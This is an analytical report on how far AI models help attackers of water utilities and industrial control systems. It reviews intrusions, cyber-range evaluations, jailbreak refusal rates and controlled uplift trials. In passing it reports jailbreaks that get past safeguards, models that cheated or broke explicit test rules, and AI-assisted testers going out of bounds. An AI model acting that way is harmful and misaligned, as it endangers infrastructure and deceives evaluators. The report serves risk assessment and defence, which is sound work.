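AI therefore probably wrote at least some of ZionSiphon, but nobody has proved it. The analysts inferred this from the code, and none of them has published a conversation between the malware's author and a model, of the kind Gambit recovered in Mexico. There is much less doubt that the program did not work. All four companies thought so of the version they examined, and none of Darktrace, Dragos or Nozomi reported an infection at a water plant.

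Nozomi also considered what would happen if someone built a working version. Its analysts noted that plants choose chemical pumps to suit their normal operating range, so a computer command can't make a pump deliver a vastly larger dose. Nozomi thought good engineering should limit the effect of even a working attack of this type. Not every plant has good engineering, though, and Nozomi acknowledged that water cybersecurity is underfunded.

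Commentators disagreed mainly about how much attention ZionSiphon deserved. In the SecureWorld article *ZionSiphon*, Sivesind (2026) took the program as a sign that the move from digital disruption to physical destruction "is accelerating", but it is poor evidence for that because it could not disrupt anything. Wylie called the coverage "hype" and argued that time spent on ZionSiphon leaves water utilities less time for proven intruders such as the Chinese group Volt Typhoon. Dragos counts fewer than ten publicly known pieces of malware that can threaten industrial control systems, and ZionSiphon is not one of them (CyberScoop, *Dragos*).

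Wylie's argument is persuasive for a town with one operator, who has no use for a warning about malware that doesn't work. Researchers who track attackers have more reason to care, because a failed attempt can still reveal the attacker's goals. DomainTools raised the possibility that the program's main value was in making its author look more capable than the code justified. The Russian-linked group behind the Muleshoe attack has also exaggerated its abilities, and AI makes it easier to produce something that looks frightening to a non-specialist.

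If a model did write most of ZionSiphon, it brought the author no closer to damaging a plant, because the program did not work. It may even have wasted the author's time. But it may also have let someone produce such a program who could not otherwise have written one, and that could matter more as models improve over the next few years.

### Why these cases can't measure uplift

Careful attackers are probably missing from these accounts, as they are from incident records in general. The Monterrey intruder left conversations and tools where strangers could read them, but someone who ran an open-weight model on a private computer would not leave records even with an AI company. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators document half of the careless attackers who use AI and one in fifty of the careful ones. The public record would then include five cases from 10 careless attackers and five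 from 250 careful ones, and a reader would think the two groups were equally common.

The missing cases could make estimates of AI's importance too low or too high. Skilled attackers may be getting more help from AI than anyone has seen. But an attacker who asked a model for help, received a refusal or a useless answer and gave up would probably never appear in a security company's report. The records of attackers who do get caught are also biased, because chat logs can preserve every question and answer, while reading a printed manual leaves no record. Investigators may therefore credit the model with knowledge that the attacker already had or could easily have found elsewhere.

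Most of the detailed evidence comes from companies that sell cybersecurity. Gambit published its Mexican findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Dragos recommends that organisations monitor their industrial networks and sells products for doing so. These commercial interests don't make the findings false, and Gambit's evidence was solid enough for both AI companies to ban accounts. Security companies can also benefit from playing down a threat. Dragos and Nozomi both did so with ZionSiphon, which let them present themselves as more discerning than a competitor. AI companies also have reasons to emphasise the requests their models refused.

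Outside specialists generally agree with Dragos that AI saves attackers time but doesn't fundamentally change how they break in. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told Sabin that AI lowers the "time, cost, and expertise" needed to exploit existing weaknesses. Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace said it gives attackers more speed and reach. Their agreement is some evidence, but limited, because most of these specialists work for security vendors and are interpreting the same few incidents, and none of them gave Sabin any measurements.

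The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody observed the Monterrey intruder attempt the same survey without AI. Dragos's comparison between hours and weeks rests on its analysts' experience of how long such work usually takes, which they are well placed to estimate.

Gambit's findings offer the closest thing to a comparison of intrusions with and without AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the intruder broke into several of the Mexican organisations manually. The same person or group could therefore get into some government networks without relying on AI, which suggests that AI helped less with breaking into office networks than the amount of AI-written code implies. This is not a fair test, though, because the organisations had different defences, and the intruder may have saved AI for the harder ones or used it more as the campaign went on.

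Nor does the failure at Monterrey show that AI-assisted attacks on control systems usually fail. By the same calculation that gave an upper limit of about 8 per cent for injuries in the 2023 campaign, one failure in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as high as 95 per cent:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/1} = 0.95$$

The case is consistent with almost any chance of success with AI and provides no estimate of the chance without it, so it can't be used to estimate uplift. The August advisory doesn't give the number of attempts or successes, so it doesn't allow even this rough calculation.

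The models have also changed since these attacks. The Monterrey intrusion took place in January 2026, and ZionSiphon dates from mid-2025 or earlier. In October 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported on newer research that found this improvement. An investigation published months after an attack will usually describe what an older model did for one attacker.

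## What controlled tests of AI models show

Researchers can use a capability evaluation, a structured test of a model or of a person using one, to learn what a model can do without waiting for an intrusion. They can pick the newest model, repeat the attempt ten times and record every step. But they have to build an imitation of the target, and the results depend heavily on how closely it resembles the real system.

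The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs many of its tests on cyber ranges, which are isolated, simulated networks where attacks can do no harm. The model receives a goal and access to the network, then works without human help. The table compares three of these ranges. A token is a fragment of text, and a token budget limits how much a model can read and write during one attempt.

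| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates | Small company network | Industrial control system | Company network with strong security |
| Steps | 32 | 7 | No set route |
| Tokens per attempt | Up to 100 million | Up to 100 million | 73 million in the best model's median run |
| High score | 7 of 10 attempts (reported July 2026) | 3 of 10 attempts (May 2026) | 12 of 12 attempts (December 2026) |
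| Defences | None | None | Automatic protection, but nobody responding |

### The industrial range

Cooling Tower is the most relevant of the three to water, and early scores on it were poor. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of Cooling Tower's seven steps, and no attempt completed more than three.

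In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, also failed to finish the range. It got stuck in the sections that simulate ordinary IT, so AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautioned that the result did not show the model was bad at attacking OT. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed the range in three of ten attempts.

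With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 7 and 65 per cent. Even a low rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At 30 per cent per attempt, five independent attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. But retrying is easier in a simulation than at a real utility, where a failed attempt might stop a pump or set off an alarm, and staff might disconnect the equipment before the next attempt.

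The Decoder describes the technology in Cooling Tower as the kind used in power plants and factories, and the range does not simulate a water system. Some of the skill should carry over, because factories and water utilities both use PLCs. But the model starts each attempt with access to the network, and nobody is watching. The range also has no operator who can switch to manual control and no full water tower to keep the taps running.

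### How fast the scores rose

Test results from before 2025 are now mostly out of date. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in early 2024 completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level hacking tasks, which are suited to someone with a few years' experience or less. By 2025 they completed half. In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier.

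Scores on The Last Ones followed a similar path. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts in April, and its newer version did so in six of ten by May. Luck can't explain the rise from 1.7 steps to complete attacks, but it could easily explain the difference between three and six successes. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time.

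AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

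These estimates are becoming less useful as models improve. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The expert times are uncertain too. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress* put the expert time for The Last Ones at 14 hours, but AISI later gave it as 20 hours.

### A network with no planted weakness

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no built-in route for the attacker to find. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and, despite its name, contains no power plant. It is still relevant to water systems because an intruder can sometimes reach a water plant through the utility's office network.

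On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both of these OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. By the method used earlier for the injury rate, 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent:

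$$0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78$$

The result for GPT-6 Astra is a little weaker, because any run that stopped early might have gone on to fail. Both results still surprised AISI, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The headline figure of five hours is for the fastest run, which cost about $50. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Almost any criminal group could afford either amount.

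AISI gave many reasons not to treat the range as a real company. It had no security staff and no AI system responding to alerts. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the computers lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had none of the cloud services most organisations now use. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

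Some of these caveats matter less for a small water utility. A town with one operator has no security staff, so the absence of defenders makes Zero Energy more like that town's network. The range is also better protected than many utilities. AISI spent five months designing and securing it, while EPA inspectors found water systems where all the staff shared one login. The result is less likely to apply to a large city's utility with its own monitoring team.

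The security company Irregular found clearer limits when it tested GPT-6 Astra on finding previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success on 63 per cent of Easy challenges, 30 per cent of Medium ones, 39 per cent of Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14, 15 and 17 per cent respectively, and also on none of the Elite ones. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. An attacker can enter a device that has no login without finding a new flaw.

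### Safeguards

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards before testing them on Zero Energy, which makes sense for measuring what a model can do. Someone using the public version would face refusals and monitoring, so the scores apply most directly to an attacker who has got past the safeguards or stolen the model.

In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The share of requests not refused therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41 to 8.5 per cent.

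OpenAI also says in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, its safety report on the model, that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, including over longer tasks. OpenAI ran these tests itself, using jailbreak methods it knew about, and attackers may find others. The company can respond by monitoring accounts and tightening limits on suspicious users.

GPT-6 Astra thus became both more capable and harder to misuse. These changes may roughly offset each other for an amateur who depends on a commercial model, but not for an attacker who can use a model without safeguards.

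### Tests on industrial equipment

The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI agents, models that can use software tools and act over many steps, in an isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapting when blocked and moving physical equipment within minutes. In one case, a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

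The speed is the most worrying part for small towns, because an operator who looks after several systems could still be driving to the site after 16 minutes. The perfect score is harder to interpret because it is a count of scenarios, not attempts, so it doesn't give a success rate. Moving equipment also shows only a loss of control, which human intruders caused at dozens of sites in 2023.

In a defensive research project with Anthropic, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic says this took far less time than a human expert would have needed.

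In the method PNNL (2026) describes, researchers receive a report of an attack and an agent built on Claude reconstructs it. The researchers then test the reconstruction against their defences and update those if necessary. The project is good evidence that AI can save experts time on a water system. It isn't evidence that a novice could plan such an attack, because the agent starts from an account of one and specialists handle the rest. Defenders may benefit from the time saved as much as attackers do.

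Academic researchers have also begun to test agents on real controllers. *PLCBench* (2026) connects agents to PLCs that run a physical process and tests whether access to a controller leads to a lasting physical effect. It points out that a controller can accept a command that has no effect on the process. The controller's own program may also undo the change, or the effect may be too brief to matter. A test that counts every accepted command as a success will therefore exaggerate the danger to a plant.

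This corrects a weakness in simpler tests, which stop once the AI agent gains control. An agent could score well on those tests even if, like many human intruders, it would change whatever it reached without knowing what would follow.

### People with and without AI

Measuring uplift requires comparing two similar groups of people, only one of which has AI, so testing a model alone can't show it. The research organisation RAND ran such a comparison for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 participants attempted three complete attacks, with half the participants randomly assigned to use AI. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

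On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. Novices with AI who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, but this result was not significant either.

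AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Safeguards slowed people down, since half of those with AI had at least one request refused.

A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a real effect. If each group had 40 novices and about half of them succeeded, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 22 percentage points. A trial of that size could easily miss a real gain of 18 points, which would be a large uplift by the standards of this subject. For the harder attacks, if nobody in either group succeeds, the measured uplift is zero, but that may mean only that the task was too hard for the models of the time.

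RAND soon found that this was the case when its researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs its own programs, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour and that the whole set cost less than $20. People with a chatbot and eight hours had failed the harder ones. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions to the agent and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

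Uplift for a novice on the harder challenges appears to have risen from about zero to nearly 100 percentage points in less than a year, but Sperisen and colleagues did not test this by giving the agent to a new group of novices and comparing them with a control group. It is still reasonable to think that many novices could have repeated the result, since the researchers deliberately contributed so little. The original trial is evidence about chatbots from 2025, so it does not prove that AI in general barely helps amateurs.

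The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams but weaker results for less skilled ones, the opposite of the pattern in RAND's trial. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those with AI may have differed from the others in other ways.

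EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) examined reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Novices with AI understood programs about as well as experts did. But AI was least useful for finding flaws, where its false alarms made people trust it less. Experts also still needed their own knowledge to check its answers. An attacker using AI to understand an unfamiliar treatment plant, with no expert to check the answers, might have similar trouble telling which ones are wrong.

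RAND's challenges did not include industrial equipment, and no published trial appears to compare people with and without AI on industrial control systems. Nobody seems to have measured, therefore, how much AI helps people attack a water plant.

### Open-weight models

AI companies can't monitor or ban people who run open-weight models privately. How long utilities have to prepare therefore depends partly on how far these models lag behind the best closed ones.

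In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate was based on two Chinese models. GLM-5.2, the stronger one, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from seven months earlier on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. An attempt on a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the older Claude models. But V4-Pro was much weaker on the range called The Last Ones, so an attacker using it might have to pay for many more attempts.

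Later that month, the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test, models tried to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, while the leading models achieved it for 20 flaws on average.

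Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one with similar skill would have appeared between August and November. This projection is rough, and AISI warned that its estimate of the lag did not show whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's jump in skill. No evaluator appears to have reported an open-weight model completing Cooling Tower.

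More recent scores suggest the gap is still closing in some respects. In one update of Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*, which ranks models by hacking ability, the top Chinese score for carrying out attacks rose from 47 to 70, while the top American score was 86. This comparison is between countries, though, and not every Chinese model is open-weight.

In October 2026 Moonshot reported that it had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. This reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33 per cent. Much of the model's hacking skill probably comes from general programming ability, which a developer can't remove without making the model less useful.

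The approach still has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, which people with a copy of the weights can often reverse. However, AISI studied the same technique in open-weight biology models and found that the removal was effective but would not necessarily last if someone trained the model further.

### Why scores may be too high

Most ranges leave out things that make real attacks harder. On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, a model can set off any number of alerts without penalty. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested agents on simulated company networks, included some defences. It found that agents could complete a fair share of the tasks but were far from reliable over a whole attack, and their results varied a lot between runs. They also left warning signs when they met defences, though such signs are useful only if someone is monitoring for them. These tests came before GPT-6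 Astra, which may be more consistent.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one AISI study used shortcuts or broke explicit rules to reach the answer. If an evaluator counts such an answer as a success, the score overstates the skill the test was meant to measure. Some of this behaviour would be useful in a real attack, since criminals have no reason to follow rules either, but shortcuts that exist only because of how researchers built the test would not be.

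### Why scores may be too low

Capping the number of tokens a model can use lowers its test scores. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress*, raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent and required no extra skill from the person running the model. AISI expects scores to keep rising beyond 100 million. It caps its shorter tasks at only 2.5 million tokens because, without a cap, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they can handle. Real attackers can use as many tokens as they can afford, though a longer attack gives staff more time to notice it.

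The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In an earlier edition of Booz Allen's index, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 with a score of 13, while Claude Mythos led with 80. Booz Allen then paired Sonnet 5 with inexpensive software, and the result undercut the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Evaluators who use a simple set-up may therefore dismiss a model that a determined attacker could make much more dangerous.

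In most of these tests, the model also works alone. At Monterrey a person directed the intrusion, although Dragos found that Claude did most of the technical work. Someone who knows water treatment could correct a model's mistakes about a plant and tell it which equipment matters. According to Zorz, AISI acknowledged that human guidance might have improved the results on Zero Energy, but it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

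## Which stages of an attack AI makes easier

AI helps more with some stages of an attack on a water system than with others. The evidence that it helps is strongest for breaking into ordinary computer networks and gets weaker for stages closer to affecting the water itself.

### Finding a target

Attackers have not needed AI to find poorly protected water systems. In 2023 they found dozens of internet-exposed controllers, and WaterISAC already considered such devices trivial to find. The attackers in the August 2026 warning also located equipment by ordinary means, according to NSA, CISA and other US agencies.

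AI could still change which targets attackers consider worth the effort. Some plants run equipment so rare that few attackers would have bothered to study it. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint argues that studying it now takes "$3 and three minutes with an LLM", as quoted by Alspach (2026) in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*. The price is a figure of speech, and no published case appears to show an attacker choosing a water utility because AI made its equipment easier to study. Tests provide little evidence about this stage because evaluators usually give the model its target.

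### Getting in

Intruders broke into water utilities many times before they had capable AI models. AI has since written tools for the intrusion into the office network at Monterrey and, according to the August warning, scripts for entering industrial controllers.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of AI's help. The researchers recruited 40 penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired testers with similar experience and randomly gave one of each pair an AI agent. Each tester then had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network.

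All 40 testers got into the outer part of the network, but 13 of the 20 testers with AI found weaknesses on internal machines, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. If AI had made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand.

AI may give little help to an attacker who can reach a water system's controller directly from outside the network, but a good deal to one who has to get through the office network first.

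Yu and colleagues also ran the agent without a person. It found more weaknesses than the average unaided tester but never reached an internal machine. The person with the highest individual score worked without AI, so expertise still had value. However, the agent did not use a leading closed model, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved the Zero Energy range without human help. RAND's earlier trial found smaller differences, perhaps because its participants used models from 2025.

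### Understanding the plant

At Maroochy, Vitek Boden understood the control system because he had helped install it. The groups active since 2023 mostly skipped this stage and changed whatever they could see. AI could therefore make more of a difference here than at the first two stages.

Dragos found that, within hours of the Monterrey intrusion, Claude recognised the importance of a server linked to the control systems. Recognising such a server does not reveal which pump a town depends on or what would happen if that pump stopped.

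The security company Frenos examined the next step by asking ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Success depended heavily on the model. Sabin reports that three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered advanced did so in 18 to 32 per cent. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36 per cent and the best American open-weight model 5 per cent. Frenos ran 2,520 attempts at complete plans, or about 250 per model if it divided them equally, so chance can't explain differences this large.

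The models received information about their targets, and nobody carried out the plans. A plan that looks sound to an evaluator might fail at a real plant, where staff may have changed the equipment since the drawings were made. Frenos also didn't test people planning without AI, so its percentages measure what the models can do, not how much they add to what people can do without AI.

Frenos's co-founder, Harry Thomas, told Alspach that AI gives attackers knowledge they might once have had to get from an engineer. That seems right for knowledge of equipment, which manufacturers document, but less clear for knowledge of a particular town's plant, much of which the operator may never have written down.

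### Causing an effect

Human intruders have stopped pumps, overflowed a tank and burst a pipe without any known help from AI. There is no confirmed case of an outsider deliberately making a town's drinking water unsafe, and no investigator has reported AI causing a physical effect at a water utility. The evidence that AI can cause physical effects comes from laboratories, where AI agents have moved industrial equipment and completed AISI's industrial cyber range.

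AI may also cause unintended effects. Yu and colleagues told testers which machines they were allowed to touch. Fifteen of the 20 testers with AI went outside those limits at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. The AI group made 505 out-of-bounds attempts and the other group made eight, though four people accounted for most of the 505.

The finding matters even though criminals have no permitted area to stay within, because industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected commands. Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt essential operations. An attacker who lets an agent explore a utility's network might therefore stop a pump they didn't know was there.

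### Surviving the response

Boden kept disrupting Maroochy's pumps for weeks, but the groups active since 2023 have seldom held control for long once staff noticed. In July 2026, utilities shut down the affected control computers and sent people to run equipment by hand, according to American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable*.

The agencies that issued the August warning wrote that AI helps attackers adapt quickly to defensive measures, but described no case in which this prolonged an outage. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alerts. That would help an attacker stay hidden before causing any effect, but would help much less once the water had stopped and everyone knew something was wrong.

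Tests provide almost no evidence about this stage because the main ranges include no operators. Part of the response also happens away from the computers, when someone drives to a pumping station and turns a switch.

### Grading the evidence

The grades below describe how good the evidence is, not how large AI's effect might be. "Strong" means a controlled comparison of people with and without AI agrees with a real case. "Moderate" means real cases or laboratory tests show AI doing the work, but nobody has made such a comparison. "Weak" means the evidence is mainly expert opinion or inference.

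| Stage | Done without AI? | AI in real attacks | Tests | Evidence that AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Yes, often | No clear case | Hardly tested | Weak |
| Getting in | Yes, often | Tools for an office-network intrusion; scripts for controllers | Large gain deep inside a test network | Strong for office networks, weak for exposed devices |
| Understanding the plant | Seldom, and best documented for an insider | Recognised an important server | Some models planned attacks reliably | Moderate |
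| Causing an effect | Disruption, yes; unsafe drinking water, no confirmed case by an outsider | No confirmed case | Models moved laboratory equipment | Moderate for disruption, none for unsafe water |
| Surviving the response | Seldom for long | No confirmed case | Operators absent from the main ranges | Weak |

### How the stages combine

An attacker who needs several stages has to succeed at all of them, so the chances multiply. Take an invented attack with three stages, which have chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2:

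$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.09$$

Suppose AI raises the chance at the second stage from 0.5 to 0.8:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.144$$

The uplift is 5.4 percentage points. The utility then takes its equipment off the internet, which cuts the chance at the first stage to 0.1:

$$0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.016$$

The attacker still has the better tool but now has a lower chance of success than before AI. If a contractor later reconnects the equipment, that chance rises to 0.144, whereas before AI the same mistake would have raised it to only 0.09.

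Help at an easy stage adds little. In the example, even a perfect tool for the first stage would raise the chance of passing it only from 0.9 to 1, and the overall chance of success from 0.09 to 0.10.

Multiplying in this way is safe only if the stages are independent, or if each number already assumes success at the stage before. Murray and colleagues took the second approach and asked their experts how likely each step was once the previous one had worked:

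$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times P(s_3 \mid s_2)$$

Here $s_1$ means success at the first stage, and the vertical bar means "given".

The difference can be large. Imagine that half of all utilities are weak, with a 0.9 chance of success at each of two stages, and half are strong, with a 0.1 chance at each. The average chance is 0.5 at both stages, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. The true average is 0.41, because the utilities that are easy to enter are also the ones that are easy to disrupt:

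$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1}{2} = 0.41$$

A defence can also change the later numbers. If disconnecting equipment stops mostly less skilled attackers, the few who still get in will be more skilled than average, and the figure of 0.016 will be too low.

### More attempts or better ones

The expected number of successful attacks in a year is also a product:

$$\text{successes} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success})$$

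Doubling any of the three factors doubles the result. In the invented example, AI made each attempt 1.6 times as likely to work. Two attempts at the old chance of 0.09 would help the attacker slightly more, giving about a 17 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts can also offset a defence that works well against a single attempt. Six attempts at the reduced chance of 0.016 would bring the chance of at least one success back to about 9 per cent.

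These calculations assume that attempts are independent and have no downside for the attacker, but each one risks exposing the attacker or alerting other utilities. In the estimates that Murray and colleagues collected, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of added risk, partly because the estimators expected police attention and limited resources to keep that number low. Most of the estimators were language models playing the role of experts, and they considered AI as of late 2025, before agents could run long attacks for a few hundred dollars.

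Doc McConnell, a former CISA official at the security company Finite State, told Alspach that AI lets attackers carry out ordinary attacks faster and in greater numbers. McConnell expects the volume of attacks to matter most.

### Disruption and harm to health

An attacker who only wants to cause trouble needs few of the stages. Locking staff out of an exposed controller takes almost no understanding of the plant and can be a nuisance even if the crew restores service within hours. The July attacks disrupted service in several places, but officials reported no evidence that they had made drinking water unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI.

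Much more has to go right for an attacker to deliberately harm people's health, including at the stages where the evidence that AI helps is weakest or absent. If two further safeguards in the invented example each fail one time in ten, the chance of success falls from 0.09 to 0.0009 without AI and from 0.144 to 0.00144 with it. AI still multiplies the chance by 1.6, but it now adds only about 0.05 percentage points. That increase could still matter, because poisoning a town is far worse than stopping a pump. But detecting it would take an enormous number of incidents, so a clean record can't rule it out.

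Estimates of AI risk can obscure this distinction. Murray and colleagues express all harm in dollars for simplicity, though they acknowledge that attacks on infrastructure could kill people. Such a model may be useful for comparing the cost of outages, but it doesn't estimate how likely people are to fall ill.

The two kinds of harm can overlap. A careless attacker who stops a pump can lower the pressure enough to let contaminants into the pipes. More nuisance attacks therefore make accidental contamination more likely, even if no attacker becomes capable of causing it deliberately.

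### Who gains most

A complete novice has the most to learn, but access to AI does not provide the skill to use it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) grouped contestants in a hacking competition by how they rated their own skills. Of those with little hacking experience but considerable experience with AI, 64 per cent reached intermediate or high scores. Of those with little experience in either, 85 per cent solved one challenge or none. These results rely on self-ratings and come from a contest, and RAND's later experiment suggested that newer agents need less skill to operate. Even so, a novice would have no way to check an agent's account of a treatment plant.

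Murray and colleagues left amateurs out of their infrastructure scenarios because they judged attacks by amateurs unrealistic. That may be right for a well-defended plant, but it fits exposed devices less well, since intruders with limited abilities have been disrupting those for years.

Criminals skilled in IT probably gain the most new ability from AI. They can already get into an office network and tell when a tool isn't working, but they know little about pumps. The Monterrey intrusion fits this description fairly well. These criminals may have little reason to use the new ability, because they can demand a ransom for office files without understanding the plant. The gain matters most if disrupting the water supply becomes a way to get paid, or if a government hires them.

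State groups have specialists and time. Sabin reports that suspected Iranian hackers have long studied American infrastructure, including how industrial controllers work. They would therefore learn less from a model than a novice would. AI is more likely to help them work faster and study more utilities at once. A small improvement for a state group could still be more dangerous than a large one for a novice, because the state group starts much closer to causing serious harm.

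Published estimates don't establish which stages AI makes easier by the most. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more. In their infrastructure scenarios, better AI drew more attackers towards large facilities, but successful attacks increased more at small facilities than at large ones.

### Four readings of the same evidence

People who have seen much the same evidence disagree about what AI is doing to the threat. They are partly talking about different stages.

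**AI widens the pool of capable attackers.** According to the August warning, AI sharply reduces the expertise and time needed to build tools for attacking industrial equipment. Samuel Linares of the consultancy Accenture told Alspach that a model could guide someone who knows nothing about operational technology into "doing very dangerous things". The best support for this view would be a trial in which novices with AI outperformed similar novices without it on industrial equipment. It would also help if seized computers showed that people with no technical background had carried out attacks that required an understanding of the plant.

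Based on the Monterrey case and its other investigations, Dragos concludes that AI mainly speeds up known methods. This view would gain support if intruders moved from the office network to the controls faster each year while their methods and backgrounds stayed the same. Dragos also writes that attackers will need less industrial knowledge as models improve, which is close to the agencies' position. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, and Dragos was describing an intrusion from January 2026.

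**Exposed devices were already so easy to attack that AI adds little.** The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the July attackers used "low sophisticated tactics", and SecureWorld compares the exposed controllers to a front door left open. Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology told the Inquirer that the same weaknesses should in theory appear in all 50 states, because so many utilities use the same equipment. If AI does add little, attacks should fall as utilities disconnect their controllers, even if models become more capable. Evidence that attackers had switched to well-protected utilities would count against this view.

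**AI also helps defenders.** AISI spent two weeks using several models to search a test version of its own research platform for faulty settings, and fixed several real problems. Wieczorek thinks AI could make it affordable to design protection for equipment when only a dozen units exist, a market too small for most security companies. To show that AI helps defend water systems, laboratory results need to be backed by evidence from utilities, such as a shorter delay between finding a weakness and fixing it in towns without security staff.

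The third reading is the most convincing for the July attacks, and the second is the most convincing for what happened at Monterrey. The first is more of a forecast, because it depends on AI helping attackers understand the plant. The models' plans for that stage are impressive, but nobody has compared how people perform with and without AI help.

### Attack and defence

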